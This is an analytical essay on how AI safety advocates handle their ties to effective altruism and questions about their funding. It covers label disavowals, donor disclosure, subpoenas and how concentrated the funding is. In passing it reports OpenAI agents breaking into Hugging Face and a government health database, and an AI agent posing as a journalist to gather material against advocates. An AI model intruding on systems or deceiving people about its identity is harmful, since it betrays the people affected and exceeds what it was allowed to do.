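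In 2026 opponents used the ties anyway. The White House memo groups them under the heading "The Anthropic knot". On the left, Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization". The company listed its shares on 19 November. A day later Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, sorted its newly rich employees into open effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight" and the merely "EA-curious". Critics who think like this treat not using the name as evidence of concealment.

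Two smaller episodes show how little control a speaker has over a disavowal. The article that eNCA published says that Dario Amodei "now distances himself" from the movement, but the caption under his photograph says that he "now denies any link". He could reasonably deny being a member, but denying any link, as the caption has him do, would be absurd. Amodei can decline the name, but he can't stop others from claiming him for the movement. Singer, one of its founding figures, did so in October when he wrote that effective altruists had inspired the heads of AI labs to call for a slower pace, and linked to Amodei's own essay.

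The distancing didn't keep him out of the memo. It may have helped with investors, customers or officials in ways that outsiders can't see, and Anthropic did sign the White House accord. It may also have lost the company friends. By late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it. The interviews probably explain only a little of the split, since a company worth $1 trillion and a movement that fears its product had plenty of other reasons to fall out.

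### What a denial leaves behind

Denying an accusation may not fully clear a person's name. In experiments reported in *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, Wegner, Wenzlaff, Kerker and Beattie (1981) showed people newspaper-style headlines about supposed political candidates and asked what they thought of the candidates. Some people read an accusation linking a candidate with the Mafia, some read the same idea as a question or a denial, and others read a neutral headline. The question did nearly as much damage as the accusation. The denial did less, but it still left people with a worse impression than the neutral headline.

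In Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016), participants read a damaging claim about a fictional politician and then a correction. They largely accepted the correction but still rated the politician lower than people who had never seen the claim did. If the same holds for the label "effective altruist," an advocate could persuade every listener that it doesn't apply to them and still be viewed slightly less favorably than if it had never come up.

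Both experiments favor the person denying the charge, because the charge was false and nobody later produced evidence for it, such as a pledge number. A denial that a reporter can refute should do worse. But the experiments may also overstate the harm of a denial, because everyone knows what the Mafia is, whereas most voters couldn't define effective altruism, so the denial might mean nothing to them. The headlines are a better guide to how reporters and legislative staff would react, since those groups are more likely to know the term.

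The closest evidence on guilt by association within EA comes from Rethink Priorities, which found that people who had heard of FTX differed in their opinion of EA from people who hadn't. The researchers didn't assign anyone to hear about FTX, so part of that gap may exist because people who follow financial scandals differ from those who don't. The finding is also about how a fraudster affects opinion of a movement, while an advocate would want to know how the movement affects opinion of a bill.

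### Breaking with the movement over its ideas

Some people who work on AI risk have gone much further than declining the label. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and before the Pentagon's post, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Suicidal Compassion* in AI Frontiers. In it he attacks the philosophy behind much of EA, though the administration's supporters would call him a doomer.

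Hendrycks is criticizing total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the largest sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel. Total utilitarians count every being's wellbeing impartially, whatever its species. He argues that AIs may turn out to be sentient, far more numerous than humans, and able to feel far more pleasure from the same resources. If so, total utilitarians should give the resources to the AIs, even at humanity's expense. Hendrycks cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise giving such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He thinks even this compromise shows that utilitarians would choose the AIs over humans if they had to.

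He then names people, citing the house Dario Amodei shared with Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's marriage and Askell's former one. He describes utilitarian influence at AI companies as an "insider threat" and wants the government to block it once AI can do more of the research itself. He proposes replacing utilitarianism with "Eigenism", which says you should care about others in proportion to how closely you are connected to them.

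Hendrycks's argument is weakest where it moves from the philosophy to the people. He concedes that perhaps none of those he names would endorse human extinction. His main figure is Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI would be morally superior. This is one person's guess about a whole profession, and it leaves unclear how many of the 10% are effective altruists or work at Anthropic. Effective altruists have also objected that he assumes impartiality is wrong because he dislikes where it leads, and that caring more about those closest to us could excuse favouring one's own sex, race or nation. But one of them, in the forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, called the essay well informed and told fellow members to be ready to answer it.

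This break is a much better reply to the label than "I don't identify with that terminology", because it addresses beliefs, gives reasons, and could not be mistaken for a line from a communications adviser. It also answers the accusation that everyone worried about AI shares one ideology.

The essay is weaker on money, because it doesn't mention any funding from effective altruist organisations. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a profile of Hendrycks, reports that critics point to $6.6 million he received from such organisations, and question whether he can be a neutral researcher while he is a paid adviser to Musk's company xAI. The $6.6 million is the critics' figure, not a total from grant records.

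Past grants don't make Hendrycks's argument wrong. If anything, attacking former funders is the opposite of what we would expect if their money had swayed him. But he spends a paragraph on who lived with whom in 2016, and a reader may fairly apply the same standard to him. One sentence about his centre's funding would have dealt with most of this. Without it, an opponent can say that he is hiding something while accusing others of quiet influence.

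This also hurts other advocates. The White House memo, which followed later that month, has a line about machine minds that is close to Hendrycks's complaint. A utilitarian safety researcher at a small non-profit now has to answer both the memo and Hendrycks.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day Anthropic went public, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies, is too open to handing the future to AI, and should let "humanists" take the lead. This argument suits left-wing critics better than conservative ones. An advocate could disagree with the movement on these grounds for years without contradiction, provided that their own money doesn't come from the same companies.

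### Owning the name

Singer wrote the most combative defence, in direct reply to the Pentagon's slogan. He said little about whether he was an effective altruist and instead defended the movement's record. He argued that effective altruists had warned a decade ago that AI might not do as we wish, and that recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database had borne out the warning. He qualified this by writing, "I am not an AI doomer." But he spent much of the piece on Trump's approval rating, cuts to foreign aid and tax cuts for the wealthy, which would make a conservative who already half believed that EA was a left-wing project more certain of it.

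*Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) seems better aimed at a sceptic. Olvera was a diplomat in west Africa when she flew to California for the movement's 2017 conference. She lists work unrelated to AI that EA money has funded, such as early support for the campaign to build more housing, bans on the pesticides that people in poor farming countries often use to end their lives, and efforts to get lead out of paint and turmeric. She then says what she doesn't care for, including research into how much insects feel, which she compares to the obscure specialisms that universities support.

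She also disagrees with part of her own side, the wing of AI safety that puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 50%. She calls this wing a loud minority and reports that MacAskill found its best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disappointing. This is the "admit and disagree" answer from someone who still calls herself an effective altruist. But she also says, based on her own conversations, that more of its members privately see a smaller risk and convey certainty to spur people to act. That claim is especially useful to opponents who call the warnings a performance because it comes from an ally.

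Olvera also says that many people now join AI safety because they worry about AI and not through EA, and she thinks it is becoming a separate movement in practice. At least one writer on the EA Forum disagrees with most members about slowing AI down but still identifies as an effective altruist. Asking people whether they are effective altruists is therefore a poor way to find out what they think about AI policy.

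Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA that the scrutiny was a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, and that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. It is unclear whether this wins over anyone outside the movement. Robinson pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October, but people who attend an EA conference are already interested. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended, said that the focus on AI had at first put him off and that he had been "totally wrong". But his change of mind was about AI, and he didn't credit it to anyone's willingness to call themselves an effective altruist.

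The best evidence for owning the label is still that respondents reacted warmly to Rethink Priorities' description of EA, but they read it without the attack. Owning the label did at least get a reply into print. The article gives Robinson and others several paragraphs, though only after repeating "wacky cult", "The AI Doomsday Cartel" and the references to shrimp.

### The argument inside the movement

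Since FTX collapsed, effective altruists have argued, mostly on grounds of honesty, about distancing themselves from the movement. One side holds that people who ask about your EA ties usually know something already, so an evasive answer confirms their suspicion and adds a new one. A writer who made this case in 2025 thought people had no obligation to advertise the name and could leave the forum and talk about AI in ordinary terms. The writer objected only to evading a direct question, and attributed the habit to something like trauma. Members had watched the movement's wealth and reputation collapse within days, and had come to think that outsiders cared about it as much as they did.

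Others replied that the fear was realistic. One participant estimated that perhaps 20% of people in tech would recognise EA and that few would give it much thought, but another thought that AI workers in Silicon Valley were a fair bit more aware of it and often had bad associations with it. Someone who recruits for EA organisations said that several strong candidates had turned down leadership jobs because they didn't want people on the forum picking over their personal lives.

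There is also a free-rider problem. Each person who drops the name protects themselves a little but makes things worse for those who keep it, because respectable people have the most to lose and so are the most likely to leave. Several members said this exodus damaged the name as much as Bankman-Fried did. That leaves the movement's angriest critics to describe it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that EA has no spokesperson, but concedes that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Olvera complains that much of the movement has stayed silent during the administration's attacks.

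Some university EA groups have turned into AI safety groups, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of EA, now concentrates on AI. Critics of this shift fear that an organisation that hides its reasons for long enough will forget them and end up chasing meetings and prestige. But a campaign that requires people to accept a moral philosophy before they can support a safety test will stay small. An activist with PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, stopped identifying with EA partly because PauseAI has to be open to people who don't share EA's precepts. The activist always explains the connection when asked directly.

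MacAskill has argued that the movement should stop managing its image. He thinks the "PR mentality" that followed FTX failed even as PR. Since EA says unpopular things and will be controversial whatever it does, he argues, its members may as well concentrate on what they think is true. This is good advice for a philosopher but less useful to someone trying to get a bill through a state legislature, who needs votes from people who don't care about the movement's character.

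### One question, four answers

Suppose a reporter asks Daniela Amodei whether she or Anthropic has anything to do with effective altruism. Of the four answers below, only the one about terminology is hers. The other three are invented, and the table compares each one with the public record.

| Answer | Identity | Beliefs | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, nothing at all." | Fits: she has never publicly taken the name | Contradicted by the wedding page and early giving | Contradicted by the trust, the investors and her marriage |
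| "I don't identify with that terminology." | Fits | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| "I've never used the name. I gave to GiveWell in my twenties, my husband co-founded it, and many colleagues are effective altruists. Some in the movement think nobody should build what we build, and I disagree." | Fits | Fits: the company is building it | Fits, but omits the trust and the early investors |
| "Yes, I'm an effective altruist." | Contradicted by what she told *Wired* | Fits in part | Fits, but gives no detail |

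Accepting the label can also fail the check. If she doesn't think of herself as an effective altruist, it would be untrue to say she is one just to look candid, and a reporter would compare the claim with the *Wired* interview. The long answer is the best one, although an opponent would quote only "my husband co-founded it". A careful reporter would still ask about the trust, which she could address in one more sentence.

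The same four answers would score differently for other people. A union official with no EA funding could give the flat denial accurately in every column. Singer could accurately give only the last answer. Hendrycks has already given most of the long answer, except the part about his funding.

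## Disclosing who pays

When Hendrycks broke with effective altruism's philosophy, he said nothing about his centre's funding, which is the part an outsider can check most easily. Any reply about money has to be consistent with what a reporter could find in an afternoon.

An organisation has four choices. It can publish all its funders before anyone asks, as Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, does. It can confirm a funder only when someone asks. It can disclose only what the law requires, which is a lot for a super PAC and very little for a 501(c)(4). Or it can refuse to answer. The last two overlap, because a 501(c)(4) that refuses to name its donors is normally obeying the law, but refusing also lets a reporter write that the organisation "declined to comment".

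Some donors will give less, or nothing, if their names go on a website, and a published list saves opponents from having to compile one. Whether disclosure is still worthwhile depends partly on how much opponents could find anyway.

### What the public records show

A super PAC must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the name and employer of anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. Anyone can search these filings online. But donations that arrive in roughly the last three weeks before an election appear only after the vote.

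Non-profits file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that anyone may read. It shows the group's income, its spending, its highest-paid contractors and the organisations it gave grants to. The public copy leaves out donors' names, but foundations and other non-profits have to list the grants they make, so researchers search the givers' returns to find part of the group's income.

Coefficient Giving also publishes a list of its grants, with the recipient, amount and date of each. The list appears sooner than a tax return and is easier to read. It doesn't include personal gifts from Moskovitz or Tuna, and it may not include money that other donors give on Coefficient Giving's advice.

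Tax returns often don't show who originally gave the money, because it came through a donor-advised fund. This is an account at a sponsoring charity that a donor puts money into and later recommends grants from, and the tax return names only the sponsor. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, seems to get much of its money this way. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts about $30 million in grants to it in its funders' returns. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that in 2023. Almost $18 million came from charities that mainly run donor-advised funds, such as National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable.

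The published list of grants can fill some of these gaps. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, but the tax returns show only $100,000 under a similar name. The most likely explanation is a $6.5 million grant in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where Open Philanthropy has kept an advised fund.

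### Following the money at Public First Action

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that advocates for AI safety rules, sends money to three PACs. Public First is nonpartisan, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. Public First Action's former name is nearly the same as the first PAC's, which can make the funding harder to trace.

An outsider would start with the PACs' FEC filings, which in the spring of 2026 named six individual donors. They included Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, who work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave the most, $500,000. The filings also listed Public First Action itself as a donor. Its 2026 tax return may not appear until November 2027, a year after the midterms, and will leave out its donors' names.

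On 12 February Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million, on the condition that none of it went to influence federal elections. Public First Action had by then begun to pass money to the super PACs, and Anthropic's condition meant that this money had to come from someone else. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million came from donors whom no public record names. Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors.

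On 30 June Public First Action said that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given nothing more since February, so about three quarters of the total came from others. In July Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million, again barred from election use.

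| Money | Amount | Where an outsider can see it | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to Public First Action, February and July 2026 | $40 million | The donor's announcements | Anthropic |
| Gifts straight to the linked PACs, by spring 2026 | Up to $500,000 each | FEC filings | Six named people |
| Transfers from Public First Action to the PACs, by spring 2026 | At least $5.5 million | FEC filings, under Public First Action's name | Unknown |
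| All money except Anthropic's, to 30 June (includes the two rows above) | About $60 million | The group's own total | Unknown, apart from people who gave straight to the PACs |

Wang's claim that Anthropic supplies most of the 501(c)(4)'s money is hard to reconcile with these figures. Anthropic's $40 million is at most two fifths of what the network says it has raised. Wang could still be right if most of the other donors gave directly to the PACs, but FEC filings would then name them. Public First Action could settle the matter by publishing a list of its donors. By not doing so, it helps a version of the money charge that may well be wrong to persist.

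Anthropic's condition also settles less than it seems to. It is a real legal limit, but if the company's $20 million pays for staff, polling and public education, other donors' money can go into election ads, so the gift still helps with campaigning.

What makes the refusal awkward is that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Transformer grants that the two kinds of transparency guard against different dangers, since a secretive AI developer might build something catastrophic and a secretive donor might buy a congressman. Its complaint is that in both cases disclosure lets the public check what is going on. The group also accuses Leading the Future, the rival super PAC, of being less than forthright about its aims, but Leading the Future names all its donors. (It has gaps of its own. It funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) with undisclosed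 donors, and it took $100,000 from Perplex AI, an entity separate on paper from Perplexity, which as a government contractor may not spend on elections.)

Cohen told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard", and he has a point. In November the *New York Times* reported that at least $26 million had reached a cluster of Democratic super PACs through a non-profit formed only weeks before, according to Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint about it. But common practice is a weak defence for people who present themselves as more careful than the industry.

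Public First Action's refusal doesn't seem to have put donors off, since $20 million arrived in the last ten days of June and Anthropic added its second $20 million in July. Without a total from the time of Transformer's article, though, it's hard to say whether giving sped up or slowed down. Nobody has measured the effect on voters. Openness might not have helped much with campaign finance reformers either. Anthropic had announced its gifts, but the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) still treats them as an industry buying influence. It lists Anthropic alongside OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's founders among AI donors who have given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their sources.

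### The case for keeping donors private

The best argument for refusing to name donors is that powerful people can punish them. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because members had lost jobs and faced threats after their names became public. The Court relied on that case in 2021 when it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their biggest donors. Bolster and Wheat (2026) argue in *‘Shield from the Majority’ is under attack in Alaska* that the Court should also strike down Alaska's requirement that political speech carry donors' names. The *Washington Examiner* published their piece in August, four weeks before its investigation into who backs groups that warn about AI.

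People who fund AI safety work have new reasons to be afraid. The president has described opponents of AI as traitors, and his administration awards contracts and opens investigations. Some donors may also work for the companies they want to regulate. According to Gizmodo, Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, said before its launch that he was talking to wealthy people across the industry, including at Anthropic and OpenAI. An OpenAI engineer who gave to Carson's group would be paying to fight a super PAC that OpenAI's president funded, and would have an obvious, innocent reason to want anonymity.

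I don't think this argument stretches to cover election ads, though.

The Supreme Court has also treated election spending differently from other advocacy. In *Citizens United* (2010), the ruling that let companies spend without limit on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for that spending. Voters have a reason to know who is trying to sway them, and that reason doesn't apply to a group that only publishes research. A 501(c)(4) could therefore ask anyone who wants to fund election ads to give directly to a PAC, which must disclose its donors. Six of Public First Action's supporters had already done so.

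A group can also disclose how many donors it has, what share of its funding comes from the largest, and how much comes from people who work at AI companies, without naming anyone. With these figures, a group that really does have many donors could answer the charge that it depends on one.

### Horizon and Open Philanthropy, 2023

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon wrote in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows across Washington through Horizon. Fortune (2023) retold the story within days, describing more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

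According to the online news programme TYT (2023), Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded and runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows disagree about the danger. All of this may be true, but it addresses what the fellows think, and the story was about who paid them. TYT's presenter repeated *Politico*'s comparison with a pro-Israel lobby that paid for Middle East policy fellows in Congress. Viewers would see a conflict of interest in that case whatever the fellows believed.

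Horizon could have offered the better defence that outsiders have paid for congressional fellows for decades, including scientific societies since the 1970s. "Covertly" was also a strange word for a grantmaker that publishes its grants. But a senator's aide who sits next to a fellow doesn't check a grants database. A line about funding in each fellow's introduction to an office would have informed the aide at no cost.

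The replies did not stop the coverage. A week after *Politico*'s story, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported on several more policy groups, most of them linked to EA. VentureBeat ran articles in December and January, and quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who had called EA-linked funders "an epic infiltration" in a later *Politico* piece. By then members of Congress were raising concerns about a possible research partnership between the government's standards agency and RAND, a think tank whose chief executive has long had ties to EA.

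Mark Beall, another of VentureBeat's interviewees, could answer the charge more easily. A former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, he ran a company called Gladstone AI, which he said had taken no venture capital or philanthropic money. He also said that Pentagon officials had worked on AI risk long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". This is a very good answer, but only people with no such funding can give it.

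Horizon survived the story, and its funders' tax returns show more than $11 million in grants to it for 2024, the following year. Nearly all of that came through donor-advised funds, so outsiders can find fewer donors' names in tax records than they could in 2023. New supporters may have found these funds convenient, but an opponent could present the change as concealment, and only Horizon can show otherwise.

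### The OpenAI subpoenas, 2025

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk over its conversion into a for-profit company, and it suspected that Musk was paying some of its critics. It sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that many of the subpoenas demanded every source of funding the group had ever had and all its documents on OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI also demanded communications about SB 53, California's AI transparency law, from Encode, which had worked on the bill.

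Encode said that Musk did not fund it. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that Encode had given this as its formal reason for handing over no documents and that OpenAI had not responded by October. Calvin had waited until the governor signed SB 53 before going public because he didn't want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

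Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, gave the most effective answer. He pointed out that OpenAI could have seen from his tax return that the group took in less than $75,000 the year before. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he told Field. The San Francisco Foundation got a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI's representatives in a meeting months earlier that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk.

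In this case, the coverage shifted to OpenAI's own conduct. After the *San Francisco Standard* broke the story in September, The Decoder ran the headline *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. After Calvin's thread in October, its headline was *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

Disclosure probably deserves little of the credit. OpenAI had specifically alleged that Musk was behind its critics, with little evidence. It had also asked for Calvin's private communications about a bill, which looked like an attempt to learn how Encode lobbied. Joshua Achiam, one of OpenAI's own team leads, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Encode had only said who didn't fund it, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, complained that its funding was not "fully disclosed". He said he was still curious whether it was working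 with OpenAI's competitors. An advocate accused of having effective altruist backers can't rely on a denial about Musk.

The episode also strengthens the case for privacy. Midas's sources included former OpenAI employees who had spoken in confidence, and a full answer to the subpoena would have identified them to the company. Johnston avoided having to hand over everything, but insurers then refused to cover his group, in at least one case because of the dispute. The group's public tax return showed that it had almost no money, but this did not protect him.

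### Does it help to go first?

Psychologists use "stealing thunder" to mean revealing a damaging fact about yourself before an opponent can. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle ran two mock trials. Some jurors never heard the damaging evidence, some heard it from the opposing lawyer, and some heard it first from the side it hurt. In both trials the evidence did less harm when the side it hurt raised it first, apparently because jurors found that side's lawyer more credible.

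*Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that the advantage of disclosing first disappeared once the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them. An opponent of an AI bill could do the same by saying that its sponsors "only admitted" their funding to get ahead of the story. *Stormy Weather* (Arpan and Pompper, 2003), which tested the tactic on journalists, found that it made an organisation's spokespeople more credible but also made the journalists more interested in the story. An advocate who announces a Coefficient Giving grant that no reporter was looking for may therefore prompt unwanted coverage.

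Research on political ads is less encouraging, and suggests that naming its donors can make a group less persuasive. Dowling and Wichowsky, in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), showed people an ad from an outside group attacking a candidate. Those who also learned about the group's donors were more supportive of the candidate under attack. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), by Ridout, Franz and Fowler, found that attack ads from an unknown group worked better than a candidate's own, and that naming the group's donors removed that advantage. So a bland name does help a group persuade people, as long as they don't know who funds it.

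These results are consistent if a group does best when nobody finds out who funds it, but does better to disclose early than to be exposed. The choice then depends on how likely exposure is. It is close to certain for a group whose grant is on Coefficient Giving's public list and whose opponent has a research budget. The donor's identity matters too. Few Americans had heard of Open Philanthropy in 2025, so naming it might do a group little harm with voters. Naming Anthropic might do more, because most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies.

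Disclosure also doesn't make a speaker any less biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, and those who also had to disclose that incentive suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase.

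### Exposing the accusers' money

Advocates can also ask who pays the people making the charge. Johnston (2026) did this in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that had attacked AI safety advocates. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each line of attack spiked just after Coxon resigned.

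Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake, including Leading the Future, its backer Andreessen Horowitz, the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the White House, and the *All-In* podcast. Johnston concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Johnston's data support a weaker conclusion. He chose the accounts because they were pushing the narrative, so it is unsurprising that they pushed it hard, and the sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from industry. A spike right after a thread with 173 million views is also what you would expect from annoyed readers who weren't coordinating. Johnston acknowledges that some prolific critics had no known industry ties, that a few were on the left, and that well-funded groups really are trying to spread the message about AI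 risk. He also has an interest in the dispute, because he founded a group that campaigns against OpenAI and received one of the company's subpoenas.

The counterattack is stronger when it rests on narrower findings. In January, Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) described suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Similar wording is much better evidence of coordination than similar timing. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email to the group from Michael Chen, supposedly a journalist writing about "anti-AI radicalism". Model Republic found that Chen was an AI agent and that the website Chen wrote for seemed to be linked to OpenAI through its ownership.

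Reporters have also examined the industry's claims to popular support. Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) tied to Leading the Future, boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found from Google and Meta data that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up, or about a dollar per supporter. The supporters seem to be real people, but some ads told them that "Congress must act now", and they may not have realised they were joining a campaign against state AI laws. The group also had a marketing agency offer influencers $5,000 a video to warn about China's AI, according to Obsolete.

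This answers the astroturfing charge better than the funding charge. It shows that the accusers do what they accuse others of, and on a similar scale, since Curi reports that Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million. But it doesn't tell a legislator who pays the advocate. Opponents can also use the same tactic. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (17 September 2026) used it against organisations that warn about AI, including the Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer.

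Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had already used that connection. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reported that the Digital First Project, another group he led, was legally part of American Resolve, a non-profit set up by an executive of the consulting firm Targeted Victory. Tax returns showed that American Resolve had spent over 75% of its money in 2022 and 2023 with that firm. Leamer replied that Open Philanthropy and other EA-linked bodies had funded or employed Transformer and its staff, and that all of them were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI".

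Leamer was right about the funding, and readers should allow for it when considering which groups Transformer chooses to investigate. The funding has no bearing on American Resolve's tax returns, which anyone can look up. Transformer had also criticised Public First Action, a group on its funders' side of the argument, which is some evidence that its funding doesn't determine everything it prints. It could print Leamer's accusation in full because it had already published a list of its donors, and it added a link to that list. When Transformer asked Leamer who funded his three organisations, he did not provide a list.

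## Finding other funders and renaming the old one

Leamer could change the subject to Open Philanthropy because that funder has paid so many of the people who criticise his side. When a group has one large donor, an opponent need only say that a billionaire pays them. Listeners can infer that the donor has influence, since a donor who could close the office never has to give an order. The grants are also easy to look up. In mid-2025 anyone could read Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* list and find $4.1 million for the research group Epoch AI, along with grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and several Berkeley projects.

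An AI safety group also becomes associated with its donor's other causes. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative think tank, has a long profile of Coefficient Giving. Much of it covers Moskovitz and Tuna's gifts to Democrats, including $20 million they promised in 2016, and the criminal justice groups that one programme officer recommended, several of them Black Lives Matter chapters. None of this concerns AI, but a Republican staffer who looks up an AI testing group's funder will find it.

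### How concentrated the money is

Sacks took his account of the funding from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the groups that warn about AI. According to Fortune, she traces much of their money to a small circle that includes Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's creator Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Her description is more accurate than "one donor", though one donor did give most of the money in 2025.

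The most useful public count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. It covers thirteen funders, including Manifund itself, and Manifund calls the figures rough. Adding up its table gives these shares:

| What is counted | Coefficient Giving | All thirteen funders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $409 million | $566 million | 72% |
| 2025, without Coefficient's fund for mixed catastrophic risks | $324 million | $481 million | 67% |
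| 2026, expected | $1 billion | $1.85 billion | 54% |
| 2026, expected, without the OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | $1.6 billion | 62% |

The table leaves out governments, companies' own safety teams and people who give directly to groups, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. Some money also appears twice, because funders give to one another. But Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public lists omit some very large grants, including $160 million for an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems.

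The 2026 figures are much less certain. Coefficient's $1 billion budget covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If only $600 million of it went to AI, Coefficient's share would be 41%. The OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to give $250 million, had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

An advocate who denied in 2025 that one funder paid for most of this field was wrong. That denial may be true by the end of 2026, mainly because of money from a foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

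### The new name

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its communications director, Naina Bajekal, explained why in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Outsiders treated Open Philanthropy as another name for Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, although it had begun to advise other donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. Coefficient Giving told EA Forum members that it had met journalists who thought it was part of OpenAI and applicants who thought it was part of George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

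Bajekal's other reason for dropping "Open" is more awkward. The founders chose the word in 2014 partly to signal unusual transparency, and staff used to publish notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. Bajekal writes that this "didn't scale well" as the organisation grew. A critic could fairly note that a funder accused of hidden influence took "open" out of its name because it had become less open.

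Sacks can't have prompted the renaming, though he had attacked Open Philanthropy only about a week before. Its leaders had started debating the name in February and had shown the new one to staff in October. Earlier bad press may have contributed, though Bajekal doesn't mention any.

The biggest practical change was that programmes became funds that other donors can join. Each fund has its own page, which names donors who consent to being listed, and its own list of grants in place of one central database. The mission and the partnership with Good Ventures didn't change. Coefficient Giving answered "Nope" when asked whether its relationship with EA would change.

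The claim to have many donors is partly true. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. So roughly four fifths still came from the couple behind Good Ventures. The proportion may be higher for AI, because the two large pooled funds Coefficient Giving advertised are for reducing lead poisoning ($125 million) and speeding up economic growth ($120 million).

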